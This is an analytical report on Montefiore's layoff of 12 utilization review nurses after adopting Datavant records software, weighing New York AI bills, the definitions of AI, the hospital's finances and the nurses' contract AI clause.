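In May 2025, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced a New York bill modeled closely on the California law. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the public health law and the insurance law* (2025), uses California's legal term "health care service plan" instead of "health care plan", the term in New York's own definitions. Like SB 1120, it would leave decisions on medical necessity to licensed professionals. It covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer could not avoid it by arguing that its software was not AI.

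In April 2026, Assembly Member David Weprin introduced a more detailed bill, *An Act to amend the insurance law and the public health law* (New York State Assembly, 2026). It would prohibit insurers from denying care based solely on AI and fine them up to $10,000 for each willful violation. Each denial would have to include a signed statement of how long the reviewer spent on the case and whether they had read the patient's actual records or a prepared summary. That could help hospitals challenge hasty denials, but a reviewer who saw only the few pages selected by a hospital's software could still truthfully claim to have read actual records.

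A third bill, from Assembly Member Pamela Hunter, would require insurers to give notice when they use AI in utilization review, according to Legilist's *A 1456*.

None of the three bills appears to have become law. Hunter's was in committee at its last recorded action in January 2026, and Gonzalez's had been in committee since the same month, according to BillTrack50's *NY S07896* (2025). Weprin's went to the Assembly's insurance committee in April, and a matching Senate bill followed on May 8, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S10241* (2026). The Legislature adjourned on June 5. Any bill that had not passed both houses by then died and would need a new number in the next session, according to the *2026 Health/Mental Hygiene End of Session Bill Summary* (2026) from NYSAFP, the state's family physicians' association. All three bills would have regulated the insurers that receive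 Montefiore's records, not how Montefiore prepares them.

The New York Legislature passed a bill that might affect Montefiore as an employer. It would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year how many jobs they estimate they have eliminated, added or left unfilled because of AI, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). In late August, supporters were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). She has until the end of the year to decide. The law would not prevent layoffs like those at Montefiore, but if it covers nonprofit hospitals, Montefiore would have to report an estimate of how many jobs it had cut because of AI.

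Bills in two other states deal more directly with health workers. California's legislature passed AB 2575, which would protect workers from retaliation for using their own judgment about an AI tool's output, according to National Nurses United (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom had until September 30 to sign or veto it. An Illinois bill, which went to the House Rules Committee in February 2026, would go further and prohibit substituting AI for nursing services, with exceptions for "nonclinical activity", according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Registered Nurse Use of AI* (2026). Under such a law, a hospital in Montefiore's position would have a strong legal reason to call its software nonclinical, and a court might have to decide which meaning of "nonclinical" applied.

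## Whether the Datavant software is AI

NYSNA calls the software at Montefiore "AI-powered", while managers reportedly told the nurses it was not AI. The answer could determine whether the contract's AI clause applies. But none of the public statements or news reports on the layoffs names the product, and Datavant sells hospitals several services, some of which rely partly on its own staff.

### A company that moves medical records

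Datavant and Ciox Health completed a merger on July 28, 2021, and kept the Datavant name (Datavant, 2021). The original Datavant, which the drug development group Roivant spun off in 2018, ran a platform for managing and sharing anonymized health data, according to pharmaphorum's *Roivant spinout Datavant merges with Ciox to form $7bn health data giant*. Ciox Health worked with electronic medical records. The merger announcement, New Mountain Capital's *Datavant and Ciox Health Announce Merger* (2021), put the combined revenue at more than $700 million. In September 2026, the investment firms Neuberger and KKR agreed to buy a large minority stake in Datavant (*Datavant Secures Significant Minority Investment from Neuberger and KKR*, Pennic, 2026).

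Patients, lawyers, other doctors and insurers ask hospitals for copies of medical records. Hospitals use the term "release of information" for checking these requests and sending the right pages to the right place. Datavant does this work, and in 2023 it processed more than 60 million requests, over 15 million of them from health plans, according to Datavant (2024). Datavant (2026) claims that the company's network now includes 75 percent of the 100 largest US health systems and that it works with every US payer. It therefore serves both the hospitals that send records and the insurers that review them. Hiring Datavant is ordinary for a large hospital and gives little indication of whether the hospital is adopting AI.

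Three of Datavant's hospital products overlap with the 12 nurses' work. Its release of information service handles requests from anyone entitled to the records, while record request automation, announced in May 2024, handles only those from health plans. Denials management helps a hospital work out why insurers refuse to pay, and helps it recover the money. Elion's *Datavant Denial Management*, an entry in a directory of health software, lists tools for finding patterns in denials and submitting appeals. Denials management also includes staff training and reviews of the hospital's operations, according to Datavant's *Connecting the data for care that works*, so part of it is closer to consulting than to software.

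### How a payer's request is answered

Datavant's descriptions of its record products suggest roughly this sequence for a request from an insurer:

1. The request arrives through a digital connection, which replaces a fax or phone call.
2. The system checks that the insurer is authorized to have the records. Hospitals can set their own rules for what they release.
3. The system finds the patient and retrieves the records from the hospital's electronic record system. Datavant's *Release of information* lists connections to more than 70 such systems.
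4. Quality checks confirm that the records belong to the right patient and that they are complete.
5. If something goes wrong, such as a request the system cannot fill, a person takes over.
6. The system sends the records and logs what it sent and to whom, so the hospital can review it later.

The quality checks in step 4 would do little to help the invented patient with heart failure and kidney disease. Suppose her insurer asks on Wednesday for her medications, vital signs and the doctor's latest note. The system can confirm that the package contains all three and that they are hers. The insurer didn't ask for the physical therapist's note about her falling oxygen level, so the system counts the package as complete without it. A review nurse would add the note because it helps the hospital's case.

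Automation can still save a lot of time. In Datavant's 2024 press release, a manager at Eye Associates of New Mexico said that work that had taken two to three weeks now took a day. But this is a customer's endorsement, and an eye care practice has few long hospital stays to justify to insurers. The release does not mention concurrent review, in which hospitals often send updates before the insurer asks. Record request automation is the closest match to the nurses' descriptions of the Montefiore tool, but Montefiore may have bought something else.

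### Where Datavant uses AI and where it uses people

Prism reported that Datavant's website describes the company as an AI platform. The website uses the phrase "Next-Generation AI Platform" for one product, the Clinical Insights Platform, rather than for the company. In its June 2026 press releases, Datavant calls itself a "data collaboration platform".

The Clinical Insights Platform grew out of Datavant's 2024 purchase of technology from Apixio, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Datavant launches Clinical Insights Platform for providers, payers in VBC*. The platform picks out charts worth reviewing, retrieves them and predicts which diagnosis codes belong in them. Datavant also supplies certified coders to review the charts. The platform is meant to help produce a full record of each patient's conditions, which affects how much some health plans are paid. This is different from persuading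 an insurer that a patient needs another night in the hospital.

Datavant gained more AI in October 2025 by buying DigitalOwl, whose software removes duplicate pages from medical records and summarizes the rest. Datavant (2025) described the customers as legal and insurance professionals, but its chief executive, Kyle Armbrester, also mentioned unlocking the value of data "for all of our customers over time". Fierce Healthcare's *Datavant to acquire DigitalOwl to expand its reach in health records retrieval* reported that the AI would go into Datavant's wider platform, starting with a records business that serves lawyers and insurers. The AI could have reached hospital products in the four months before Montefiore's nurses returned from their strike, but there is no evidence that it did.

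The best evidence of AI in record release itself comes from Datavant's partnership with athenahealth, which makes software for doctors' practices. HIT Consultant (2025) described a service that receives requests, checks authorization, reviews compliance, delivers the records and bills for them, and uses AI to help check quality. If Montefiore's product has the same feature, it contains some AI, even if a person chooses every page to release.

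Datavant supplies staff as well as software. Datavant's *Get more out of health data exchange* offers hospitals a combination of "digital and staffing services" for record requests, and a hospital can run the process itself or outsource it to Datavant. Datavant's job advertisement *Lead Health Information Specialist* describes an employee who processes requests for medical records and checks that they are accurate. A hospital that outsources this work may therefore be replacing its own staff partly with Datavant employees.

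This weakens the union's main argument for calling the software AI. Shaiju Kalathil, a nurse on NYSNA's executive board, told Hughes that the company taking over the work "heavily uses A.I." for such tasks. Datavant does sell AI products, but that doesn't show that Montefiore bought one. In June 2026, six days before the union's town hall, Datavant announced that it was joining a foundation that develops open standards for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Its chief technology officer, Josh Builder, said in the announcement that "every company today can say they use AI" (Datavant, 2026).

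### What is known about the product at Montefiore

The most useful evidence comes from the nurses, who used the tool for several months. Marilyn Shuler's account to Prism and what Ajita Mathew was told about "clicking the needed clinicals" are both about sending records, not arguing with insurers. If the nurses had seen a program that wrote arguments, they would probably have mentioned it, since it would have been the strongest support for the union's claim.

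However, Montefiore may have bought more than the tool on the nurses' screens. Hughes writes that a contract with Datavant replaced the jobs, and Kalathil also speaks of giving the work to the company. The person doing the clicking could be a clerk employed by Montefiore or Datavant rather than a nurse.

Outsourcing might also explain why Montefiore's reported position shifted between July and December. The managers who said Datavant was not AI may have been describing a simple program on the hospital's computers. The executives who said they did not know the technology may have meant that they did not know what happens to a request once it reaches Datavant. Datavant could have cleared this up, but it did not reply to the Bronx Times before publication.

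The OECD's catalog of AI incidents states that the event "clearly involves an AI system" and classifies the system's task as reasoning and planning. The entry is based only on the union's claim.

### Two definitions of AI

The OECD also has a definition of an AI system, which it revised in 2023 and many governments have drawn on. It covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Inference is the most important part of the definition, and it means that the system works out what to produce instead of only copying or moving what it receives. The system does not have to make the final decision, so a program that only recommends pages for a person to send could qualify.

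New York's LOADinG Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, uses a broader category, automated decision-making rather than AI. The law deals with state agencies and does not bind private hospitals. As signed, it covered software that automates, supports or replaces human decisions, including programs that apply rules written in advance as well as programs that learn from data, but it excluded basic tools such as calculators and spreadsheets. New York lawmakers have therefore regulated simple rule-based software alongside AI.

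Neither definition automatically applies to the nurses' contract. The passage Hughes quotes from it refers to "artificial intelligence technology" without defining the term.

### Four ways to choose the records

The reports are consistent with several kinds of product. The table applies the two definitions to four possibilities and treats Montefiore as if it were a state agency under the New York law.

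| How it works | AI under the OECD definition? | Covered by the New York law as signed? | Does it fit the nurses' accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk clicks on documents | No | No | Yes, closely |
| Fixed rules pick the documents | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| A trained model picks the documents | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| A language model writes the case for medical necessity | Yes | Yes | Nothing they describe suggests it |

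**A clerk selects the documents.** The clerk opens the heart failure patient's chart and clicks on her medications, her vital signs and the doctor's note. The software copies those pages and sends them to the insurer. The software makes the clerk faster, but it infers nothing and makes no choices. This is the simplest reading of what Mathew says the nurses were told, and it fits Montefiore's description of a program that helps with paperwork.

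**Fixed rules pick the documents.** Someone at the hospital might write a rule that makes the program send the latest medication doses, vital signs and doctor's note each morning for every patient with heart failure. The program would do this reliably, but it would leave out the physical therapist's note unless the rule included therapy notes. Datavant's products already use related rules, since Datavant lets hospitals customize the conditions for releasing records.

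Under the OECD definition, a short list of such rules is probably not AI because people decided in advance what the program should produce. But one could reasonably argue that rule-based programs can be AI, since researchers have long counted "expert systems" as AI, and these reason from rules that people wrote, sometimes hundreds of them. A program that combined many rules about diagnoses, treatments and insurers' criteria to reach a conclusion would be closer to an expert system than to a list of pages. Under the New York law, the number of rules matters less because the program would be making a choice that a nurse used to make. Montefiore could reply that sending the same three pages every morning is as basic as using a spreadsheet.

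**A trained model picks the documents.** It has learned from examples which parts of a chart matter, so it might pick out the therapist's note even though nobody wrote a rule about it. The Hospitalist described an older program called Olive that used AI to learn each doctor's wording and shorthand. Olive searched months of notes, put what it found into the insurer's request form and alerted staff when it could not find something. A Dr. Yu told the publication that Olive was better at this than staff without much clinical training, who may miss terms the software recognizes.

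The nurses might not have been able to tell a trained model from fixed rules. Either could produce a list of suggested pages with a button to send them, and the user would see only the completed list. Mathew's complaint that the hospital had reduced her department's work "to a click" is therefore consistent with AI but does not prove it. If the nurses had to find every page themselves, as "clicking the needed clinicals" suggests, then neither rules nor a model selected the pages.

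**A language model writes the case for medical necessity.** Such a program might read the whole chart and explain to the insurer that the doctor halved the patient's diuretic because her kidneys were getting worse. It would be doing the most skilled part of the nurses' job, well or badly. Hospitals are already developing similar tools. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Using AI to Reduce the Burden of Prior Authorizations* describes a platform that combines a patient's notes, test results and medications with the insurer's criteria and drafts both requests and appeals. The platform's first phase covers particular drugs, including Ocrevus and Botox for migraine, a much narrower task than defending every kind of hospital stay.

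The union's press release fits this possibility best. NYSNA describes nurses who "make the case" to insurers and accuses Montefiore of gambling that AI can do a better job. But the nurses' accounts describe a tool for sending records. Datavant's denials service includes tools for submitting appeals, which could be anything from an online form to a program that writes the appeal letter. Nobody has reported that Montefiore bought that service.

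The available evidence suggests that a person most likely selects the records with ordinary software, perhaps helped by fixed rules. It is possible that a trained model selects them, but there is least support for a program that writes arguments for the hospital. A mixture is also plausible, such as a clerk choosing the pages and an AI feature checking them for errors before they are sent. In that case, managers would have been wrong to say the product was not AI, and the union would be wrong to say AI was doing the nurses' work.

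### The documents that would settle it

The most useful document would be Montefiore's contract with Datavant, especially its list of services. It should include the product's name and which tasks Montefiore's staff, Datavant's staff and the software each perform. If Datavant's employees choose the records by hand, the contract would probably list that work, because the hospital would be paying for their time.

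The contract may not explain how the software works, which could be why executives say they don't know. In that case Montefiore, as the customer, can ask Datavant for a technical description, which would show whether the product uses fixed rules or a trained model, and whether it generates text. The description would have to cover the version Montefiore uses and the features it has switched on, since a general brochure might describe AI features that the hospital never bought.

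Datavant says Switchboard, its system for releasing records, keeps a complete digital log of requests, the data released and who received it. If Montefiore's product keeps a similar log that also identifies who selected each page, a sample from before and after July 12 would show whether people are still choosing what insurers see. The log might not show whether an automated choice came from a fixed rule or a trained model, so the technical description would still be needed.

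## Whether the software replaced the nurses

Montefiore denies that it replaced workers with Datavant, but whether that is true depends on what "replaced" means. Software might do the nurses' tasks, or it might let fewer or lower-paid people do them. The hospital might send the work to an outside company that uses software. If the hospital simply stopped doing some of the work, nothing would have replaced the nurses who did it.

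The nurses' side has made all four claims at one time or another. In July, NYSNA accused Montefiore of gambling that AI could do a better job than nurses, which implies that the software does the same tasks. In the same press release, Shaiju Kalathil of the union's executive board said the nurses "are being replaced by AI". By December, Kalathil was telling Hughes that the work was going to a company that uses AI heavily, which is a claim about outsourcing and is easier to defend. The World Socialist Web Site described a system that would process more cases at lower cost with fewer licensed nurses, whatever human supervision remained. The union also warned that complicated cases "may be dropped", meaning that nobody would do that work.

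### What each kind of replacement would look like

| What "replaced" means | What one would expect to see | What the accounts contain |
|---|---|---|
| Software does the same tasks | A program that reads charts, applies criteria and answers insurers, with nobody taking over from the nurses | A tool that speeds up sending records |
| Software lets fewer or cheaper people do them | Staff use the tool for a while, then the hospital keeps some of them or gives the work to clerks | The nurses used the tool for months; "someone" was to click on the records; the hospital kept none of the 12 posts |
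| The work goes to an outside company | A service contract, and a whole unit closing at once | A contract with Datavant, according to Hughes; the whole unit closed |
| Some of the work stops | Fewer appeals and calls to insurers, and more denials that nobody contests | No published figures |

The tool arrived after all 12 nurses had been on strike for a month. Cases had piled up while they were out, which suggests that whatever Montefiore used in their absence could not keep up. The number of cases returned to normal once the nurses were back and using the tool. Nobody has described a period before the layoff letters when the tool handled the work without the nurses.

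Montefiore then told the nurses to keep using the tool. Prism's account makes this sound like the moment a temporary fix became permanent, and the instruction does show that the hospital wanted more than help with a backlog. It is weaker evidence of a plan to cut jobs, because employers often keep tools that save time. The timing is more informative. The nurses began returning on February 14, and by May 6 a union representative knew that all 12 positions would be cut, so Montefiore had seen the nurses use the tool for at most 81 days when it made the decision. That was long enough to find out whether records reached insurers faster, but probably too short to learn whether the hospital would win fewer appeals, unless it had tried the tool elsewhere or relied on results from Datavant's other customers.

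The closing of the whole unit is hard to explain if the software only made each nurse faster. If the nurses had spent 40 percent of their time finding and sending records, and the tool had eliminated that work, there would still have been enough left for about seven nurses. Montefiore kept none at any of the three Bronx campuses the department served. Either other people, such as clerks, physician advisers or Datavant's staff, took over the remaining work, or some of it stopped.

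Montefiore has not said who does the work now. The union demands that a licensed nurse do the final review, and if a nurse still checked every case, the hospital could easily respond by saying so. But its silence is only slight evidence that no nurse is involved, because employers facing a grievance often say as little as possible.

The accounts best fit either outsourcing or a handover to cheaper staff who use the tool. In the second case, Montefiore's denial could be literally true, since its own clerks, not Datavant, would have replaced the nurses. Little evidence supports the idea that software now does everything the nurses did. Nobody outside Montefiore and Datavant seems to know what happened to the hardest part of the job, judging unclear cases and arguing with insurers. That work may have passed to doctors who already had other duties, which would be hard to distinguish from dropping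 it.

### Would the jobs have gone without the software?

A common test of whether one thing caused another is to ask whether the second would have happened without the first. Here, the question is whether Montefiore, with the same finances and the same strike behind it, would still have cut the 12 jobs in the spring of 2026 without Datavant's product. If so, the software did not cost the nurses their jobs. Otherwise, it was a cause, even if the hospital's motive was to save money.

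Without the software, Montefiore would have been unlikely to cut all 12 jobs in the same way. Insurers would still have wanted records for every stay, so the hospital could not simply have closed the department. Other people would have had to find and send the records by hand, more slowly. Montefiore might have cut two or three nurses and left the rest with more work.

Montefiore could instead have hired a company whose staff reviewed charts with ordinary office software. If it would have outsourced the department either way, the nurses lost their jobs because of the decision to outsource, and Datavant's technology mattered only because it made Datavant the cheapest or most convenient choice.

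The result also depends on whether one imagines removing the software or only its AI. Suppose the product at Montefiore uses AI only to check pages for errors before they go out. Without that feature, Datavant could still have taken over the records, perhaps with a few more mistakes, and the nurses would still have lost their jobs. So the software could have replaced the nurses even if its AI did not. For its case to rest on AI rather than on outsourcing, the union needs to claim that the AI itself replaced them.

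### Montefiore's finances

The main rival explanation is that Montefiore cut the jobs to save money. Its health system lost $103.7 million on its operations in the first nine months of 2025, after gaining $147.4 million in the same months of 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Montefiore posts -1.6% operating margin through Q3*. Colleen Blye, the chief financial officer, mainly blamed the end of payments from FEMA, the federal disaster agency, and rising expenses, including higher pay under union contracts.

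The 2024 gain was unusual because it came mostly from FEMA's repayment of COVID-19 pandemic costs and from a special Medicaid funding arrangement. *Montefiore's financial comeback*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that without that money the operating margin would have been minus 3.6 percent instead of plus 2.3 percent. Operating income fell by $251 million between the two years, and revenue from grants and contracts, which probably includes the FEMA payments, fell by $232 million. Most of the apparent collapse was therefore due to the end of temporary funding. The pandemic payments had for a while hidden a long-standing gap between Montefiore's income and its costs.

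Montefiore's loss was $20.8 million in the first quarter of 2025, slightly smaller than a year earlier, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Montefiore narrows Q1 loss as CFO asks lawmakers to ensure sustainable funding*. The next two quarters therefore added about $83 million.

The credit rating agency KBRA (2026) assessed the medical center rather than the whole system. On June 11, two weeks after the layoff letters, KBRA lowered its outlook on debt that the medical center guarantees from stable to negative. It kept the rating at BBB-, the lowest investment grade. At the end of 2025 the medical center had enough cash to run for 58 days, down from 80 a year earlier. It had $1.29 available for every dollar due in the year when its debt payments are highest, down from $3.40. It had more financial trouble in the first quarter of 2026, partly because of severe winter weather and the "costly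 nursing strike". Management expected a somewhat smaller deficit in 2026 than in 2025 and hoped to break even in 2027, according to KBRA's *Albert Einstein College of Medicine, NY (Guaranteed by Montefiore Medical Center, NY)*.

Medicaid cuts do not seem to explain much of the 2025 loss, since Blye named other main causes. But Blye also said that federal funding "has been slashed" and that states could do little to fill the gap, and promised to keep "controlling expenses". *Margins hit new low as hospitals brace for uninsured surge* (LaPointe, 2026) reported that nearly half of US hospitals and health systems were losing money in November 2026, by the consulting firm Kaufman Hall's count, and that coming Medicaid changes could push more of them into loss by leaving more patients uninsured. A hospital that expected more uninsured patients had a reason to cut costs early.

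Montefiore had good reason to want savings, although it has not publicly said it cut these jobs to save money. The savings from 12 nurses would be small compared with the roughly $4 billion the health system spent on pay and benefits in nine months. If each nurse cost $200,000 a year in pay and benefits (an assumed figure), the hospital would save $2.4 million a year, minus whatever it pays Datavant.

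The hospital could also lose the savings through denials. In the invented heart failure case, losing the argument over one missing dose cost the hospital $3,089 if the lower rate was half the full one. It would take 777 such losses in a year to cancel out $2.4 million, which is only about 65 for each nurse who left, or a little more than one a week.

KBRA named insurers' increased claim denials as a threat to Montefiore's plan to break even. That gave the hospital a reason to keep people who contest denials, unless it expected someone or something else to do the work about as well. Cost can explain why Montefiore wanted to cut jobs, but it doesn't by itself explain why the hospital closed this department. Datavant's product helps explain that choice. Most plausibly, Montefiore cut the jobs to save money, and Datavant's service made the cut possible. If so, the hospital would probably not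 have cut all 12 jobs without the service. Whether AI made any difference is a separate question, and there is much less evidence on it.

An internal proposal for the Datavant contract would be the best test of this account. If it listed the 12 salaries among the expected savings, Montefiore would find it hard to maintain that the two decisions were unrelated. If the hospital had budgeted to close the department before it considered Datavant, the union's account would be much weaker.

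### Other health care layoffs in 2026

Hospitals and the companies that serve them cut many jobs in 2026, and few gave new technology as the reason. Trinity Health, a nonprofit with 91 hospitals, comes closest to an openly declared case of outsourcing. It said it was laying off 557 information technology workers and handing some of their work to an outside company because of financial pressure and increasingly complex technology, according to *Trinity Health to lay off 557 IT workers* (Jill Hughes, 2026), an article on the trade site Healthcare Dive. Trinity announced the restructuring in June, months before the layoffs. In January it had also cut 10.5 percent of its billing and payment collection jobs, which are closer to the work the Montefiore nurses did.

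Outsourced work can move again, and billing companies have cut jobs too. Conifer, which handles billing for hospitals, announced more than 1,000 layoffs in September, months after the hospital chain CommonSpirit said it would end its contract with Conifer early, as Wicklund (2026) reported in *Conifer to lay off over 1,000 workers*. Altera Digital Health, a health software company, also cited the end of contracts when it cut 133 jobs on Long Island, according to Pennic (2026) in *Altera Digital Health Files WARN Notice to Cut 133 Melville Roles*. Losing a client is enough to explain a contractor's layoffs, but it doesn't show whether the client then gave the work to its own staff, another contractor or a program.

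Money is also a common explanation for hospital job cuts. Mass General Brigham in Boston began cutting clinical and operational programs in October, when it was reportedly more than $300 million behind budget (Landi, 2026, *Mass General Brigham cuts jobs impacting clinical, operational programs*). But profitable hospitals cut jobs too. UPMC, a Pennsylvania health system, made $286 million on its operations in 2025 (Becker's Hospital Review, *5 health systems back in the black in 2025*). It still laid off about 200 people in June 2026 and eliminated about 300 vacant positions.

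UPMC explained its layoffs by saying that it "regularly assesses" its services, according to *UPMC to lay off 200 employees, cut 300 open positions* (Halleman, 2026). Northwell Health, New York's largest private employer, used almost the same words in October when it eliminated what it called a limited number of positions, according to *Northwell Health lays off 'limited number' of workers across the organization* (Ocasio, 2026). An employer could say this about any layoff, whether it followed new software, a bad year or a change of managers. A group of unionized nurses and other clinicians at UPMC said that when the system cuts staff, the duties often fall on nurses. At Montefiore the reverse may have happened, with the nurses' duties falling on doctors or clerks.

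Mercy Health's hospital in Springfield, Ohio, is phasing out dozens of technicians who watch patients' heart rhythms on monitors. A spokesperson said it was "upgrading patient monitoring technology" to send information straight to the staff at the bedside. Wilkins (2026), in *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI*, calls the new system AI, but the spokesperson mentioned only technology in the quoted remarks. The case is still clearer than Montefiore's because the hospital itself openly connects the job cuts to the new equipment and has said who will get the information instead.

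### Why official figures rarely settle the matter

Federal job statistics don't record why people lose their jobs. Health care added 22,000 jobs in July 2026, the month the Montefiore jobs ended, while hospital employment fell by 400, according to Jill Hughes's *Healthcare job growth decelerated in July* (2026). The 400 is the net change across all hospitals in the country, so it is too broad to show the loss of twelve jobs in the Bronx. Even several thousand jobs lost to software wouldn't be visible in that figure if other hospitals were hiring.

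New York asks employers about automation only when a layoff is large. The state's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires companies with at least 50 full-time employees to give 90 days' notice of a mass layoff or closure. Since 2025, the notice form has included a question about whether technological innovation or automation is a reason for the job losses.

Montefiore has more than enough employees for the law to apply, but this layoff was too small to trigger it. A mass layoff must generally include at least 25 full-time workers at one site who make up at least a third of the staff there, or at least 250 workers whatever their share. Closing a whole unit also counts, but only if at least 25 people lose their jobs. Montefiore laid off 12 nurses, fewer than half that number, even counting its three campuses as a single site. It gave them 45 days' notice. Based on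 these cuts alone, the law did not require it to give 90 days, file the form or answer the form's question about automation.

The form might not have settled much anyway, because employers fill it out themselves. Montefiore would presumably have repeated its denial to the state. The AI reporting bill awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision would have the same weakness. An employer that is unsure whether its contractor uses AI could honestly report none.

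Private counts also depend on what employers say. The best known in the United States comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It adds up the job cuts that employers announce and sorts them by the reasons the employers give. For 2025, it attributed about 55,000 of roughly 1.2 million cuts to AI. The count can be too low because employers have reasons not to mention AI, especially if they have a union contract that restricts its use. It can also be too high because a company may prefer telling investors that it is adopting AI to admitting that its sales are falling. Montefiore has given no public reason for the cuts, so there are no grounds for listing the 12 jobs under AI in a count of this kind.

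### The entry in the OECD's catalog

An entry in the OECD's catalog of AI incidents can originate from an accusation. The AI-generated text on Montefiore states as fact that the hospital laid off the nurses "and replaced them with AI-powered software". It attributes to the union only the claims that this broke contracts and raised concerns about patients and workers.

The entry's explanation of why the case counts as an incident drops even that attribution. It refers to "labor rights violations" as fact, although NYSNA's grievance was still unresolved in December. It also calls the use of AI "the direct cause" of the harm. It mentions Montefiore's reply but dismisses it because "the layoffs are attributed to AI replacement". The union was the one that attributed them to AI, so the entry is using the union's allegation as evidence that the allegation is true.

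TechSpot had made a similar but smaller change, attributing the claim to NYSNA in its article's summary but not in the headline. A system that builds its entries from news reports can easily omit such attributions.

A researcher who downloads the catalog to count cases may never see the OECD's disclaimer. Such a count would include Montefiore as an employer that replaced 12 nurses with AI, based on one side's claim in a labor dispute.

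## Whether the layoffs broke the nurses' contract

When NYSNA made the layoffs public, Shaiju Kalathil of its executive board called them "a violation of the contract that we recently won by going on strike". The accusation is based on a short passage about AI that Montefiore's nurses had ratified less than five months earlier. The published parts of that passage do not prohibit the hospital from cutting jobs. At most, they required Montefiore to meet with the union, and NYSNA says the meeting never took place.

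### The two parts of the AI clause

One part of the clause lets Montefiore's employees use their clinical judgment to override patient care decisions that come from AI or machine learning (software that learns from examples), according to the New York news site Gothamist, which obtained a copy of the tentative agreement.

The other part applies "if artificial intelligence technology causes a diminishment" in staffing, Hughes reported, or if it interferes with or undermines nurses' ability to care for patients. Montefiore is then supposed to meet to "avoid those impacts".

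*NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses’ strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital* (Schreiber, 2026), published by the World Socialist Web Site, quotes a longer extract from a different contract, the one at NewYork-Presbyterian. Nurses there ratified it ten days after Montefiore's nurses ratified theirs.

| | Montefiore | NewYork-Presbyterian |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses' judgment | Nurses may override patient care decisions from AI or machine learning | A nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation may use clinical judgment |
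| What triggers a meeting | AI "causes a diminishment" in staffing, or gets in the way of patient care | AI "directly causes a diminishment in the current levels of employees" |
| What has to happen | Montefiore meets to "avoid those impacts" | Both sides "meet and discuss, in good faith, methods to avoid such impacts" |

The same union negotiated both clauses in the same winter, so the NewYork-Presbyterian text is a reasonable guide to what Montefiore's clause probably says where Hughes does not quote it. However, the Montefiore clause as Hughes quotes it lacks the word "directly", which appears in the NewYork-Presbyterian clause. If she copied it exactly, Montefiore's nurses have less to prove.

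The right to override AI does little to help the 12 utilization review nurses, because a nurse can use it only while she still has the job. Montefiore could also argue that choosing which pages to send an insurer is not a patient care decision. The nurses therefore have to rely on the duty to meet.

### The union's case and Montefiore's possible replies

NYSNA's case has four steps, and it needs all of them:

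1. The technology that Datavant supplies is artificial intelligence.
2. That technology caused the loss of the 12 jobs.
3. Montefiore therefore had a duty to meet the union before it sent the layoff letters.
4. Montefiore did not do so.

Montefiore's reported replies concern the first step. Kalathil told Hughes that the hospital says it is "not employing A.I.", and executives argue that the clause may not apply because they don't know exactly what technology Datavant uses. The hospital may well be right, since most likely a person picks the records with ordinary software. If an arbitrator finds that this is all Datavant provides, the union loses, whether or not Montefiore met with it.

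Montefiore's defense is much weaker if it argues only that it did not know whether a contractor used AI. The words Hughes quotes do not limit the clause to AI that Montefiore owns or runs, so a contractor's AI could count. If it did not, a hospital could avoid the clause by hiring a contractor and not asking how it does the work, and arbitrators generally avoid readings that make part of a contract useless.

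The union can also seek this information from the hospital. In NLRB v. Acme Industrial (1967), the Supreme Court held that an employer must give a union the information it needs to judge whether a grievance is worth pursuing. The union in that case had seen machinery leaving the plant and wanted to know where it was going and why. NYSNA could ask for Montefiore's agreement with Datavant on the same grounds, and if the hospital failed to produce it, an arbitrator could infer that it would have hurt the hospital's case. But in a dispute over what a contract means, the union normally has to prove the breach, so it helps Montefiore if the technology is still unexplained after all the evidence is in.

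Even if Datavant uses some AI, the union has to link it to the 12 layoffs. Datavant's service probably made the cuts possible, but there is little evidence that AI did. Under wording like NewYork-Presbyterian's, a sensible reading is that AI "directly" causes a job loss when it takes over the tasks of the person who leaves. Montefiore could argue instead that AI never directly causes a job loss, because a manager always makes the decision, usually to save money. But the clause would then never apply, since software cannot lay anyone off.

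The case could then depend on the missing word. If a Datavant clerk chooses the pages and an AI feature checks them for errors, the AI has not taken over the nurses' tasks, so it has not directly caused the loss of their jobs. It might still have caused the loss indirectly, if Montefiore would not have trusted the clerks without the error checks.

If Montefiore's contract contains the phrase "current levels of employees," the two sides could also disagree about which employees to count. The union would count those in the department, which went from 12 to zero, while Montefiore could count all its nurses. About 10,500 nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai ratified contracts on February 11, according to Fortune (2026), and Schreiber reports that those contracts provided for a few dozen new jobs. Montefiore could therefore add 12 nurses in the emergency room, cut 12 in utilization review and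 report no reduction. NYSNA could reply that a growing hospital would then be free to automate one department after another without holding any meetings.

### Before or after the cut

The published wording does not settle when the duty to meet begins. There are at least three ways to read it.

| When the duty begins | Argument for this reading | What it required of Montefiore |
|---|---|---|
| When the hospital plans the cut | Talks can change a plan more easily than a decision | A meeting before the letters of May 28 |
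| When the hospital announces the cut | The loss is definite, but there is still time to prevent it | A meeting by July 12 |
| When the jobs end | Until then AI has not caused any reduction | A meeting after July 12 |

The last reading fits "causes" but fits "avoid" poorly, because nobody can avoid a loss that has already happened. Montefiore could answer that the parties might still avoid further losses or reverse this one, but an arbitrator would probably find that argument strained.

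NYSNA's grievance uses the reading least favorable to the hospital, alleging that management failed to consult the union before sending the letters. The middle reading might support the union's case just as well, unless Montefiore met with the union in June. On July 1, with 11 days left, City Council Member Shirley Aldebol was still urging the hospital to hold "meaningful discussion" with the nurses, which suggests no such talks had taken place.

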